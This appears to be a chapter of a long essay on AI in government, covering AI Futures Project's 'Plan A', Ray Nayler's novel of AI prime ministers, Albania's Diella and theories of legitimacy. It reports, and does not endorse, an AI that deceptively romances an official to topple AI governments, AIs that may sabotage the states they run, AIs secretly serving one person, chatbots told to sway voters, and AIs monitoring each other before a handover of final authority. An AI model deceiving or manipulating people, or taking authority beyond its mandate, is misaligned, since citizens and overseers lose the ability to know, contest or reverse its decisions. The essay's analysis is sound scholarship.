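*AI 2027* reaches its good ending with the help of luck and virtuous people. In July 2026 AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which it calls a recommendation and "the least bad plan we currently know of". The six named authors include Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and Dean from the earlier scenario. According to Timewell, the 90-page document also sketches alternatives in which America sabotages China (Plan B), spends some of its lead on safety (Plan C) or races at full speed (Plan D), or the world stops AI development indefinitely (Plan S).

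In this story, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if nobody intervened. A series of alarming AI releases convinces the American government that it has lost control of events, and a wise president proposes joint regulation to China. Beijing agrees partly because it is losing the race and would prefer a tie. Astral Codex Ten explains that only a few companies can design or make advanced chips, so the two governments can follow each new chip from the factory to a licensed data centre that inspectors from both sides can visit. Each side can also threaten to destroy the other's chips if the deal fails, which the team calls mutually assured compute destruction. Buteau's *AI 2040 is a governance plan, not a forecast* sums up the central claim as choosing a treaty on computing power rather than voluntary promises from AI companies.

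### Who gives the orders in Plan A

The companies stay separate this time, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek and others keep training and selling AIs. The American and Chinese governments agree on a limit to what the AIs can do and raise it together, and people everywhere can use the resulting models. Other countries follow the rules in return for access, data centres and a share of the wealth, though Astral Codex Ten describes them as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers".

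This arrangement deals with two of Davidson's three dangers better than the Oversight Committee does. No small group officially has better AI than everyone else, and hidden loyalties are harder to maintain because AIs from rival companies and countries monitor each model and report anything suspicious to people.

Very few people still hold the power to set the limit. One reader in AI Futures Project's discussion thread thought the story relies too much on personal diplomacy, with the President and Xi Jinping working out limits on AI over the phone. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, by another critic, the blogger 1a3orn, examines the plan as a guide to what people should do. In reply, an AI Futures Project author said the team had debated how much structure to prescribe and chose to leave much of it open. Countries would see each other's research and otherwise improvise case by case. He thought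 this was still significantly better than having no deal and invited critics to propose something better.

AIs have a large role in government under the plan, much like the one Carl Shulman hoped for. Voters, politicians and journalists consult AI forecasters, whose reliable warnings create the political will to act in a sluggish system. By the mid-2030s only 8% of Americans have paid work, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Everyone else can live on a citizen's dividend tied to the growth of computing power. It starts at $25,000 a year in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035, after adjustment for falling prices.

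A reader asked whether the American government could decide not to pay. The forecasters could tell voters what would happen if it didn't pay, and voters could punish it at the next election. But like the Americans in L Rudolf L's story, voters would have lost the leverage of being needed as workers.

### The handover in 2040

In the mid-2030s the two governments stop raising the limit when AIs are about as capable as the best human experts. The governments don't yet assume these AIs are aligned. They keep the AIs in guarded data centres with connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades. Billions of copies work there on alignment and other problems.

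Around 2040, once people are very sure the AIs are aligned, they give the AIs control of what Astral Codex Ten calls the "sovereignty layer" of government. Presidents and party leaders still make day-to-day policy, but AIs have the final say over nuclear missiles and similar means of force. If a leader tries to launch a missile for no reason or stage a coup, the AIs refuse.

The reason to hand over any control is that the deal might not survive otherwise. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in 2026, and the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran broke down within a few years. A hidden project could also catch up eventually. AIs that nobody can bribe, frighten or vote out would remove the danger that a later government breaks its word.

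*Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* gives AIs in this position a similarly narrow job. They would stay at roughly human intelligence, avoid wild economic growth, deal with any rogue superintelligence, prevent coups and protect people's ability to deliberate about the future. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* says that the AIs would need to be able to automate both AI research and continuing safety work before a handover, but calls the argument for stopping at that level "pretty fuzzy".

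The handover would solve the problem of the committee by giving final authority to an AI outside it. A president who lost an election couldn't use the armed forces to stay in office, because the forces wouldn't obey him. But the AI would also have to decide what counts as a coup. If two candidates each claimed to be the lawful president after a disputed election, the AI's reading of the constitution would be final, and no general or court could overrule it by force.

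Kokotajlo and his colleagues want the decade before 2040 to be reversible, and the handover makes that much harder. One reader asked why the handover had to be so fast and centralised if everything was so orderly by 2038, and whether people had in effect lost control by 2031, when they were already delegating so much. Astral Codex Ten partly answers the worry about speed. It says that the story moves on to superintelligence soon after the handover for the sake of the narrative, and that if the AIs thought they needed until 2100 to be sure it was safe, people should give them that long.

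Countries would also have to decide what values their AIs should have. Each might choose for itself or leave the choice to companies and individuals, and the AIs would then settle any conflicts by bargaining in ways that people couldn't follow. Safer-4 and DeepCent-2 do something similar in July 2028, but in this case people on both sides would have spent years checking their AIs and would know about the bargaining.

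### What the critics doubt

A commenter on AI Futures Project's announcement asked why the American government doesn't take over the AI companies. The commenter noted that the companies are unpopular, that both presidential candidates in the story are looking for dramatic promises, and that the country once banned alcohol, and doubted that a government that believed superintelligence was coming would leave it in private hands. This may be the most damaging objection to the plan's way of spreading power. If both governments took over their companies, the world would have two Oversight Committees, one in each capital, with a treaty between them.

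Another reader thought the plan treats China as a single person. The deal would make ordinary Chinese people much richer, but it could weaken Xi and his inner circle, who would decide whether to sign it. The reply in the AI Futures Project thread was that they would otherwise lose the race to America, which would put them in greater danger of losing power or even their lives. That is a convincing reason to sign, but it doesn't explain why they would then let their citizens use AIs capable of investigating the Party.

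The story assumes good leadership on the American side. Astral Codex Ten acknowledges that America makes only good choices in it, while everyone else behaves naturally. In "AI 2027", virtuous people had to win a struggle inside the committee, but here they are in the White House from the start. This is reasonable in a recommendation, which is meant to show what good choices would look like, but it leaves open what would happen under the president after next.

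Good intentions at the top might also not be enough. One reader told a story in which the American regulator has 200 staff, 50 of whom joined because they care about fish near an ocean data centre. An Indian company makes its AI slightly smarter with a method it only half explains. By the time the regulator works out what happened, three other companies have copied the method, and the president has a war and an environmental conference to deal with. The reader expected regulation of research methods to slow progress by no more than half, and trusted controls on chips and factories much more because they are physical objects.

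Others doubt that anyone could hold AI at the level of human experts for so long. A commenter on Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* argued that millions of such AIs would produce superintelligence within a few years. The team answers that research needs computing power, which the treaty controls. In its model, a secret Chinese project has the equivalent of about 500,000 Nvidia H100 chips, a quarter of 1% of the world's total of about 200 million at the time, and wouldn't reach superintelligence until about 2044.

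Some critics would prefer to stop altogether. One proposed destroying the most advanced chip factories and the machines that equip them, so that restarting the race would take 10 to 20 years if the deal collapsed. One of the authors replied that this was "plausibly as good or better than Plan A, not sure". He worried that a hidden project would matter more in a world with few other computers. The proposal also has an advantage he didn't discuss, which is that would-be dictators without advanced AI would still need soldiers to rule.

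Séb Krier, who co-wrote the 2025 paper on AI and free societies with Bullock and Hammond, objected that the plan settles too much in advance and leaves little room for trial and error. In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the team replied that the opposite was true and accused him of seriously mischaracterising the proposal. It named Davidson, Richard Ngo and 1a3orn as constructive critics. Zvi was more forgiving of the plan's improbable moments, arguing that a future with no unlikely events would be even more unlikely.

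The plan is most vulnerable before the deal, judging by Davidson's own report on coups. Until inspectors are in place, the leading company and its government have exclusive access to the best AI, as they do in *AI 2027*, and they have to give it up voluntarily. Fortune (2026) reported in July on a letter calling for tools that could verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time. It also reported that over the previous two months the Trump administration had been restricting some advanced models and releasing others, with few rules and little transparency.

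## "Where the Axe Is Buried" (2025): parliaments hand over to AI prime ministers

In Ray Nayler's novel *Where the Axe Is Buried*, AI systems openly hold the office of prime minister, with wide public support. Voters know who governs them, unlike in *AI 2027*, where the Oversight Committee prefers that voters not ask much about its role.

Nayler sets the story in a future Europe and gives few places their real names. The Union is roughly Western Europe, and the Federation is plainly Russia. Most of the Union has adopted "rationalization", under which an AI called a PM makes the main political decisions. The Federation's President has ruled for generations by moving his mind into a new body whenever the old one wears out. A republic between the two has just installed its own PM, according to The Quill to Live's *Where The Axe Is Buried*.

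### Why people gave up on politicians

Human politicians had struggled for centuries over resources, migration and how much freedom people should give up for the common good. According to Fantasy Literature's *Where the Axe is Buried by Ray Nayler*, they eventually gave AI a chance on the promise that it would make decisions no human would think of. Reading Reality's *A- #BookReview* (2025) adds that people expected an AI not to take bribes, want power for its own sake or worry about re-election.

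The AI prime ministers' freedom from elections matters most, because their mandate is to serve humanity's long-term interests even when that causes hardship in the short term. A carbon tax, for example, raises fuel bills this winter but may take thirty years to produce its benefits. An election in two years would give a human prime minister a good reason to delay the tax, but not an AI that never faces voters.

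Cory Doctorow writes in Pluralistic's *Ray Nayler's "Where the Axe Is Buried"* that under the AI prime ministers, the rationalized countries are peaceful and moderately prosperous, and have finally dealt with carbon emissions and extreme poverty. Grossberg, in *Ray Nayler’s Where the Axe is Buried offers realistic cautionary tale*, adds that they balance their budgets humanely and have reduced human trafficking.

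Some reviewers found it hard to believe that voters would accept AI prime ministers. The reviewer in Speculiction's *Review of Where the Axe Is Buried by Ray Nayler* (2025) tried to accept the premise but couldn't, partly because Nayler spends only a handful of paragraphs on why people accepted machine leaders. Brian Clegg, in Pop Science Books' *Where the Axe is Buried (SF)* (2025), calls the premise extremely unlikely but useful for thinking about politics.

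Carl Shulman's account suggests how the handover could happen. After watching ministers follow an AI adviser for ten years, voters might question whether to keep paying the ministers.

### What parliament still does

Doctorow describes AI prime ministers proposing policies that tame legislatures approve. *The Professional Novel* (Notes from the Neogene) describes the countries as still parliamentary in form, while the computers decide everything from energy prices to the legislative agenda.

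Controlling the agenda gives the PM considerable power, because a parliament that votes only on the PM's proposals can reject a plan but can't choose a different one. Judging by the PMs' record, each rejection also means giving up a policy that would probably have worked.

Parliament may still have had the power to dismiss a PM, at least early on. The book's Goodreads reviews include a passage that the writer David Agranoff copied from an advance edition. In it, George, a character who talks like one of the PMs' designers, recalls that rationalization set off deadly riots in Greece. The Greeks nearly voted to "pull the plug", and rationalization survived by a single vote in a secret session. The PM then got the country out of debt, and George now calls it a success story.

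The Greeks came within one vote of getting human government back, so the arrangement was reversible at that point. But the session was secret, so ordinary Greeks presumably had difficulty finding out how their representatives had voted and punishing them.

### When the energy prices double

The reader sees the crisis through Nurlan, a parliamentary staffer in the republic. According to SFcrowsnest's *Where The Axe Is Buried by Ray Naylor (book review)*, the new PM has doubled energy prices several times and is still doubling them every half hour. A furious crowd has trapped Nurlan in a government building with other officials and some politicians. The group hopes that the riot will die down or that security forces will arrive.

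Twelve doublings in six hours multiply a price by 2¹² = 4,096, so a household that paid €100 a month in the morning would face a monthly bill of about €410,000 by the afternoon. No parliament could debate and approve a new price every half hour, especially with a mob at the door. The legislators must therefore have let the PM set prices on its own earlier, or their approval never mattered.

Characters in the story find it hard to say that the PM has made a mistake. George thinks the PM is "doing what it is designed to do", which is to work out what people need and resolve conflicts between those needs, though he admits this can look chaotic from outside. SFcrowsnest's reviewer says the public will probably go along with an odd decision because the PMs have always turned out to be right.

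After Greece, even a riot proves little. Suppose that one new PM in fifty is faulty, that every faulty one causes riots, and that half of the sound ones do too. Once riots break out, the chance that the PM is faulty is

0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.5) ≈ 0.04, or about 4%.

That is only twice what it was before, so a legislator who trusted the PM on Monday would still have good reason to trust it during the riots on Tuesday. By the same reasoning, legislators would keep trusting a PM that had broken down, at least until it did something no sound PM had ever done.

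A parliament could get around this by setting limits in advance that don't depend on anyone understanding the PM's reasons. Stock exchanges already halt trading when prices fall too far in a day, whatever the cause. A law requiring legislators to vote before energy prices could rise more than 20% would have stopped the republic's PM at the first doubling. It would also have delayed a brilliant policy that needed a sudden price rise, and a country that had adopted an AI PM to get such policies might well have refused to pass the law.

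The people with the best claim to dismiss the PM never do so, and they are now stuck in a building that the crowd is about to storm. Kirkus Reviews mentions a burning parliament. Across Europe, power systems fail, data disappears and transport stops.

### Who was in control

Nurlan is in love with Hazal, a woman he has never met, who sends him warm and worried messages. During the siege she texts him instructions, and he follows them, wrongly believing he is fighting for freedom. His actions lead to a devastating change in the PMs, according to Fantasy Literature, and he loses Hazal.

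In a Strange Horizons review, M. L. Clark writes that a most unusual deceiver has "catfished" Nurlan, drawing him into a romance under a false identity. Clark also mentions a lonely man who bonds with a being without realising it isn't human. If that man is Nurlan, as seems likely, an AI brought down the AI governments by being kind to a junior official.

Reviewers disagree about the cause of the collapse, and their explanations have very different implications for whether the PMs were aligned:

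- The Irish Times puts it down to a malfunction in one of the AI minds. The publisher's own description also calls an experimental mind faulty. In that case the PMs were never as reliable as people thought.
- Notes from the Neogene describes a conspiracy that weakens the PMs in small steps and then destroys their power all at once. The PMs could then have been faithful to their purpose until somebody tampered with them, and the failure was one of security.
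- Doctorow writes that the PMs themselves start to sabotage their states. One reader on Goodreads takes up a question the novel raises, whether an AI told to improve human society might end itself for that very reason. The reader finds this wishful. It would make the PMs loyal to their mandate to the last, though they would also have taken the biggest decision of all without asking anyone.

Reading Reality traces everything back to one human who has been manipulating events and whose motives remain uncertain at the end. This is compatible with any of the three. A reviewer on Hardcover admired the novel but found the collapse too vague for the parts of the story to fit together.

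One of the novel's characters gives a more mundane explanation of who was in control. In a line quoted on Goodreads, the character confesses that "we" misled the public into believing the machines were intelligent, when they were statistical calculators built to produce "the kinds of solutions we needed them to give". On this account, the designers governed all along and let the machines take the blame. This leaves open whether the PMs were aligned, since they would have been aligned to their designers while voters thought the PMs were following nobody's wishes in particular.

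### Nayler's own argument

Nayler told Alan Boyle, in Cosmic Log's *Dictators weaponize new technologies in fact and fiction* (2025), that the prime ministers are AI minds built to make the hard decisions that human politicians were "supposedly unwilling" to make. Nayler has spent over a decade in authoritarian states, mostly working in international development and the US Foreign Service. He calls the book a cautionary tale and a mirror of the present, and hopes its predictions will look naive in 10 or 20 years. He doesn't expect AI agents to become evil overlords, which counts against reading the collapse as an ordinary robot rebellion.

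Nayler is concerned with the idea that politics has correct answers. The Writer's Voice podcast interview *AI, Autocracy, and Afterlife* (2025) lists the illusion of rational solutions, as opposed to democratic debate, among its main topics. In the novel, the exiled dissident Zoya argues in her banned book, *The Forever Argument*, that no technology can overcome disagreement and no leader can repress it. She argues that people stay human by resisting one another, and that anyone who meets no opposition becomes a monster.

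The Federation's President stages coups against his own government so that he can promise to fix the mistakes, and Nayler says the population is "kind of in on it". Each of his new bodies comes with a fake election and a made-up family history. Conspirators plan to replace his mind with a copy of Zoya's. That would give a wise person unlimited power, which is close to what the Union tried with its PMs, and Zoya's own book gives the best arguments against it.

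The story may not support Zoya's view. Nayler told Writer's Voice that dissatisfaction will always undermine autocracy in the end. But dissatisfied Greeks rioted and their PM survived, and its later success seems to have won people over. The systems fall because a few insiders have secret technology, as one Goodreads reader complained, while the dissidents achieve little. If nobody had interfered with the PMs, the Union might have stayed peaceful and fairly rich. Notes from the Neogene asks what the "eternal flow of argument" would look like in practice, and which shared beliefs would keep it from destroying itself. Nayler doesn't claim to have an answer, and says he wants readers to finish the book asking what they should do.

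### Life in a well-run country

Forecasts such as *AI 2027* mostly follow presidents, executives and AIs, while much of Nayler's novel follows people who have no say in anything. Their stories show harms that would not appear in a table of economic results.

Palmer, the scientist Lilia's boyfriend, works in a London warehouse where a computer directs his every movement, according to SciFi Mind's *Where the Axe Is Buried by Ray Nayler*. Outside work, companies track people by their "choiceprint", a profile of habits such as which energy drink they usually buy. Lilia's home country uses similar tools to decide how far from home each citizen may travel. A character who comes to London from that country is strangely relieved that the cameras in London are used only to sell her things. Nayler described this to Cosmic Log as a "funneling of choice-making", in which whoever holds the data pushes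 people towards choices that suit those in power.

SFcrowsnest's reviewer credits the PMs with low unemployment and fairly equal opportunities, while a NetGalley reader thinks they have entrenched inequality. Both could be right if the PMs gave everyone a job but let very few people move on to a better one, and nobody in the Union would have to be cruel for that to happen.

People in the Union obey largely out of habit. Clark points out that Palmer was never very curious about the systems that shape his life until he lost Lilia and found himself in danger. Nurlan does the most revolutionary thing in the book without much political conviction, because someone he loves asks him to. Such people are easy to govern and easy to manipulate, and under the PMs they have had little practice at telling when they are being manipulated.

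After the machines stop, an old man drives a petrol car for the first time in years. The government had made driving illegal. He gives strangers lifts and tells them how wonderful it once felt to drive for no reason at all. An AI prime minister trying to reduce road deaths would have had good reason to ban driving, and most voters might have agreed. The driver's loss is also real, but it would be hard to weigh against the lives saved.

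The novel leaves out much of what a forecast has to supply. It doesn't make clear who wrote the PMs' goals, who may retrain them, or what law gave an AI executive power. It is just as vague about the recovery. Grossberg quotes a character who is cautiously hopeful that people are trying out a thousand different ways of living together, but they are doing so after a collapse that stopped power and transport across a continent, which did far more harm than voting the PMs out one at a time would have.

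### Diella, Albania's AI minister

In September 2025, five months after the novel appeared, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI called Diella as minister for public procurement, whereas the Emirati cabinet's AI is only an adviser. Diella had previously been a virtual assistant on the Albanian government's website for public services. Rama said it would gradually take over decisions on public tenders and make them free of corruption.

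He was appealing to the same hope as the novel's politicians, that software can't be bribed. Bribes could still go to the people who set the criteria for a tender or maintain the software.

Diella's legal position was much weaker than its title suggested. A presidential decree made Rama responsible for setting it up and running it, so an elected politician answers for Diella. Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament from the Democratic Party still asked the Constitutional Court to annul parts of two decrees by President Bajram Begaj. They argued that the government had created a new ministerial structure and given it powers with no basis in the constitution or existing law, according to Albanian Daily News' *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment* (2026).

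Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026) reports that the court took up the case on 26 May 2026 and rejected it by a majority on 8 October. The court held that using AI can't create, expand, transfer or replace public powers, or change who is accountable for them, so the disputed parts of the decrees had no constitutional effect of their own for it to review. It also found that the 39 members had no standing to bring a dispute between branches of the state, and that the case involved no office-holder whose eligibility it could examine.

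The final decision came out on 9 November, according to Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026). No new ministry has been created, according to the headline of Koha Jonë's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e 39 deputetëve të PD për ministren virtuale* (2026). The decrees remain in force, but the court considers Diella a technological tool with no public powers of its own. The opposition lost the case but got much of what it wanted, because an official who awards a contract on Diella's advice can't pass the responsibility to Diella.

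The ruling covers only formal authority. If procurement officials began signing whatever Diella recommended, Diella would in practice choose the winners, and there would be no transfer of power for a court to strike down. A company that lost a contract could challenge the official's decision, but it would also need to know how Diella had scored the bids.

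## The stories compared on consent, accountability and reversal

In Ray Nayler's novel, the Greek parliament keeps its AI prime minister by a single vote in a secret session, and the AI then gets the country out of debt. A Greek defending this government's right to rule could point to the vote or to the repaid debt. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf called the first kind of justification input legitimacy, which comes from the people's part in making decisions through elections, parties and public debate. He called the second output legitimacy, which comes from solving the people's problems. He matched the two to Abraham Lincoln's phrases "by the people" and "for the people".

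Most governments rely on both giving citizens a say and delivering good results. A fairly elected council that never collects the rubbish loses support, even though nobody disputes the election result. The AIs in these stories would provide public services very well, so the question is whether good results can make up for citizens having no say. *Public conception of political authority* holds that officials have legitimate authority when they act "in our name" and not merely "for us", which requires rules that reflect the citizens' own perspective. An AI that met every Greek's needs without consulting any Greek would only be acting for them.

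Bullock and colleagues warn that a government could also lose legitimacy if private groups with advanced AI become much more capable than it is. This is roughly what happens to the courts and inspectors in Hammond's timeline.

### Danaher's argument against algocracy

The philosopher John Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), argues that rule by systems people can't understand lacks legitimacy even when it works well. He uses "algocracy" to mean a system of government in which algorithms gather and organise the information behind decisions, and so limit how people can take part. This can happen without a machine seizing power. He distinguishes the worry that such systems collect data in secret from the one he addresses, that they decide for reasons no human can understand.

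Danaher adapts an argument by David Estlund about epistocracy, or rule by those who know best. Estlund thinks that even if political decisions can be right or wrong, and some people are better at finding the right ones, those people are not thereby entitled to rule, because rulers must justify themselves in terms that the ruled can understand. Danaher applies this to algorithms. He argues that legitimate decision-making must let people take part in it and understand it, and that a growing reliance on algorithms threatens legitimacy by reducing both participation and understanding.

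Danaher gives weight to both results and procedure, and accepts that one may have to give way to the other. If only results counted, a court could mistreat witnesses whenever that produced more accurate verdicts, and if only procedure counted, a respectful process would be fine even if it clearly led to a terrible decision.

Danaher's example is an Amazon warehouse where an algorithm puts each item wherever there is shelf space, so very different products sit side by side. The workers know that the system's purpose is efficiency, but they can't find anything without the computer. He expects public administration to drift the same way, from simple systems that officials can follow to complicated ones that they can't. He doesn't think it is enough for citizens to know a system's general purpose. If an algorithm picks people for tax audits, they should be able to examine and dispute the factors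 it uses, though not every line of code.

### Don't voters already trust experts?

Few voters could explain how a central bank decides on a quarter-point rise in interest rates, or how a medicines regulator weighs trial results. They accept these bodies largely because money keeps most of its value and the medicines usually work. If these bodies are legitimate on that basis, it is hard to see why an AI with a better record shouldn't be. A family that Nayler's prime ministers have lifted out of extreme poverty might also reasonably refuse to return to poverty in order to have a government it could understand.

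Danaher concedes that algorithms could find tax evaders whom understaffed agencies miss and might treat minorities more fairly than biased officials do, and that scrapping them could therefore be morally worse than keeping them. But he regards deference to experts as a compromise that people should escape if they can, and he expects data mining to widen the gap between experts and everyone else.

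That reply doesn't show that a central bank is illegitimate today. A better reply is that voters don't need to understand the bank's models, because independent economists understand them well enough to criticize them in the newspapers and elected legislators can rewrite the bank's mandate. Its governors also serve fixed terms. In June 2028 of *AI 2027*, nobody outside the committee can scrutinize Safer-4 the way those economists scrutinize the bank's models. Carl Shulman's rival AI advisers could, if their errors were independent.

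Believing an expert is also different from obeying one. A patient who ignores a good doctor is foolish, but the doctor has no right to force the treatment on her. *Political authority and expertise* quotes a slogan about orders meant to replace a person's own judgement: "No preemptive reasons without the standing to hold accountable." On this view, people have reason to listen to an adviser with an excellent record, but it should have the power to command them only if they can hold somebody to account.

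Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, objects that Danaher oversimplifies. Volkov argues that opacity undermines a government only because it leads to violations of the public's rights and of the duties that rulers owe the public. Algorithms don't seem to owe such duties in the relevant sense, so the usual standards apply to them with less force, and critics need another basis for their objection. This argument applies most to Nayler's prime ministers, if nobody is in charge of them. In the other stories a company, a president or a committee is in charge, and those people have duties even if their machines don't.

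### The duty to explain

In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022), the philosopher Seth Lazar asks three questions about anyone who holds power over others: what they use it for, how they use it, and whether they are the right people to have it. Good results settle only the first question. A ruler could pursue excellent ends by fair rules and still have no right to rule. Lazar thinks that right must come from democratic authorisation.

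Lazar adds a publicity requirement that a reasonably competent citizen must be able to find out whether the rulers meet the standards of fair procedure and proper authority. Suppose a town decides to appoint 100 litter wardens, and a secret computer system picks them at random and keeps no record. One of them orders you to pick up litter you didn't drop. The warden really was appointed, but nobody can prove it. Lazar concludes that the town tried but failed to give the wardens authority.

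Lazar compares authorising a government to giving consent. Consent is doubtful if people don't know what they are consenting to, and so is the authorisation of power that somebody will use in secret. People can also withdraw consent, but only if they know they have given it.

His standard requires only that the government be able to explain its decisions, not that it explain every one, and it may often be enough to show that a system as a whole follows the rules. But the government must be able to justify itself to the whole community as well as to the person affected. If an AI correctly refuses someone a benefit but has no authority to decide, the claimant may have no complaint about the result, but everyone else can object that nobody gave the AI that power.

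Some philosophers reject publicity as a condition of legitimacy, and think a government could be legitimate even if ordinary people had no way of telling. That may be right as a definition, but it doesn't help voters decide whether to hand power to an AI, because they can only go by what they can find out.

### Four tests

These arguments suggest four tests for an AI's role in government. Was the public told about it? Did the public agree to it? Can someone challenge a decision? Can people end the arrangement? The table lists the answers for each story based on what happens in practice, which may differ from what the law allows.

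| Story | Told? | Agreed? | Can people challenge a decision? | Can they end it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hammond, *AI and Leviathan* | Yes, about each service; nobody announces the overall change | One contract at a time, never by a vote | Through private arbitration, or by changing provider | A customer can leave, but the state can no longer take the work back |
| Shulman's AI advisers | Yes, if the advice is public | Indirectly, by electing the officials who use it | Yes, because officials stay answerable and rival AIs can check the advice | Legally at any time, but at a growing cost |
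| L Rudolf L, *A History of the Future* | In part; the official claim that humans are in the loop is false | To particular laws on jobs and licences, never to the whole | On paper; in practice people approve what AIs prepare | Probably not by 2040 |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | That a committee exists, but few details and nothing about the secret treaty | Only by electing the Vice President | Committee members can; outsiders have no clear route | Only if the committee lets go, and the treaty would remain |
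| Nayler, *Where the Axe Is Buried* | Yes | Apparently, with wide support | Parliaments can reject proposals but don't set the agenda | Greece nearly did; in the end sabotage does it |

None of the stories passes all four tests without conditions. Shulman's comes closest, and is also the only one in which AI mainly advises. Nayler's Union does best on openness and agreement, but neither protects its citizens once the prime ministers fail.

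### What Americans vote on in 2028

In the *AI 2027* election, both main candidates get roughly equal help from the superhuman AI, but the opposition candidate's AI adviser takes its orders from a committee with few of his supporters on it. An appendix to *AI 2027* warns that an AI could secretly serve one person by giving that person's competitor deliberately bad advice that looks helpful. The story gives no sign that this happens, but the candidate would have trouble finding out if it did.

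The voters have a bigger problem. Suppose a voter backs the Vice President because of the treaty with China. She has seen only the decoy treaty, and she doesn't know that her chatbot has instructions to make her feel better about AI. She might vote the same way if she knew, since peace matters a lot, but she hasn't agreed to the real treaty by voting for the decoy.

A defender of the election could reply that the voter knew enough, because the opposition candidate had made the committee an issue and most voters weren't persuaded. Voters never see the intelligence files before they choose, and nobody thinks this makes every election void.

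When a president lies about a treaty, voters ordinarily get another chance, because the next president can leave it. In this story, Consensus-1, the AI that enforces the treaty, will hold the next president to it. Voters therefore can't undo a commitment they didn't know they were making, which makes the secrecy more damaging and the permanence harder to accept.

### Leaving, appealing and renewing consent

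In Hammond's timeline, people consent by signing up. In the third essay on the Foundation for American Innovation site, Hammond points out that people already routinely give up rights to private bodies. Homeowners' associations tell them how to keep their gardens, casinos track how much they drink, and comedy clubs take away their phones. Hammond relies almost entirely on what the economist Albert Hirschman called "exit" (leaving an organisation) rather than "voice" (complaining to it). A customer can easily leave a comedy club, but a family that can't safely leave its walled city in the 2040s has no vote to fall back on. Hammond also lists it as an advantage of private companies that they don't have to respect people's rights the way governments do.

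L Rudolf L's office workers show how a right of appeal can become meaningless. Danaher cites a European directive that gave people the right, with exceptions, not to be subject to important decisions based solely on automated processing. An official with five seconds for each case might keep the decisions from being "solely" automated without protecting anyone. Danaher also doubts human review because reviewers who can't interpret the system have nothing to review. If only a few specialists can interpret it, citizens and judges have to take their word for it.

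Nayler's prime ministers raise the different problem of how long an agreement lasts. A Greek who was five years old when rationalization began never had a say in it. Elections normally solve this problem by renewing the public's consent every few years. The AI prime ministers' main advantage as rulers is that they can plan for the long term, and they can do so only because they face no elections. A parliament could review the arrangement every ten years, which would still let the AI plan much further ahead than a politician can.

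Shulman's officials can stop taking AI advice whenever they like, but that freedom shrinks as ministries lose the staff who used to do the work. A country could preserve that freedom by having some departments work without AI for a few weeks each year, as an army runs exercises. The exercise would cost money and produce worse decisions, so there would be constant pressure to cancel it.

### Would people accept it?

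A fair number of people tell pollsters they would like AI to govern. The World Economic Forum's *Would AI be better at governing than politicians?* (2019) reports a survey in which a quarter of Europeans said they would prefer AI to politicians for making policy decisions. In 2021 IE University in Spain asked 2,769 people in 11 countries about giving some of their parliament's seats to AI. Lowyat's *Survey most Europeans favour replacing lawmakers with artificial intelligence* reports that 66% of Spaniards were in favour, while 69% of people in the UK, 60% of Americans and 54% of Germans were against.

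The poll surveyed only about 250 people per country. Even with random samples of that size, each figure could be off by about six points either way, so the poll can't show whether most Germans were opposed. Oscar Jonsson, one of the researchers, linked the results to a general feeling that politics is getting worse. Some of the Spaniards may have been expressing frustration with their politicians more than support for an algorithm.

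People also seem more willing to give AI a share of power than all of it. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which more than 60% approved of decisions where AI had 25% of the weight and politicians had 75%. The same paper describes AI candidates in New Zealand, Russia, Denmark, Romania and Japan that got more attention from the media than from voters. In Tama, a Tokyo suburb of 150,000 people, an "AI mayor" candidate got 516 votes in 2022, fewer than in the previous election. These election results are weak evidence of how voters view AI, because novelty candidates usually lose.

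The largest recent set of answers comes from the Global Dialogues, a series of online consultations run by the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation. Rounds in 2025 had about 1,000 participants each. The organisation's *How the World Lives with AI* reports that 58% trusted AI chatbots more than their elected representatives, and 37% agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their government representatives. Its *Democracy and AI* gives 58% for the decisions question. That looks like a mix-up with the trust question, since the *2025 Global Dialogues Index* also gives 58% for trust and a later round again found about 37% for decisions. *Democracy and AI* also reports that 28% would let an AI override established rules or authorities if it calculated a better outcome.

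The Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* reports that participants in three rounds trusted the chatbots but not the companies that make them. Anyone who shares that view has reason to worry about the Oversight Committee, because half of its members may be technology executives.

In round nine, 1,103 people in 69 countries were asked more directly about power. Although 36.6% agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than elected representatives, only 3.7% wanted an AI to make community decisions for them. Nearly half preferred an AI that helped them understand the issues while they decided (49.7%). Only 8.4% wanted another human to decide for them, so much of the resistance is to having anyone else decide, whether human or AI.

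The Collective Intelligence Project also asked participants to assume that AI decides more accurately than humans. Even then, 65.8% said it should never decide the rules everyone lives under, and 70.6% said it should never set a criminal sentence. These answers suggest that most participants don't think output legitimacy is enough. A common explanation was that humans should decide because they are the ones affected.

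The sample limits what can be concluded from this. Participants came from a paid online panel, 67% were under 35, and most were urban and used to the internet. The Collective Intelligence Project says the exercise isn't a nationally representative poll.

### How explanations change people's answers

*Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2025) reports an experiment that comes close to the four tests. It analysed answers from 1,198 people in the UK, who each read three short descriptions of how the government handles tax, welfare benefits and bail. Some versions described human officials doing the work, while others described an AI doing it and stressed the advantages. The rest gave the same advantages but added a paragraph on one risk: that nobody could follow the AI's reasoning, that people couldn't properly contest its decisions, or that the state would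 come to depend on it.

Stressing the benefits raised average trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71. It also made people feel less in control of important decisions, even though the text mentioned no risk. When the text did mention a risk, trust fell below the level for human officials. On a scale from 1 to 7, the sense of losing control rose from 4.14 with human officials to 5.43 when the text warned of dependence, and the other two risks had almost the same effect. Between 65.6% and 70.5% of those who read about a risk wanted the state to use less AI.

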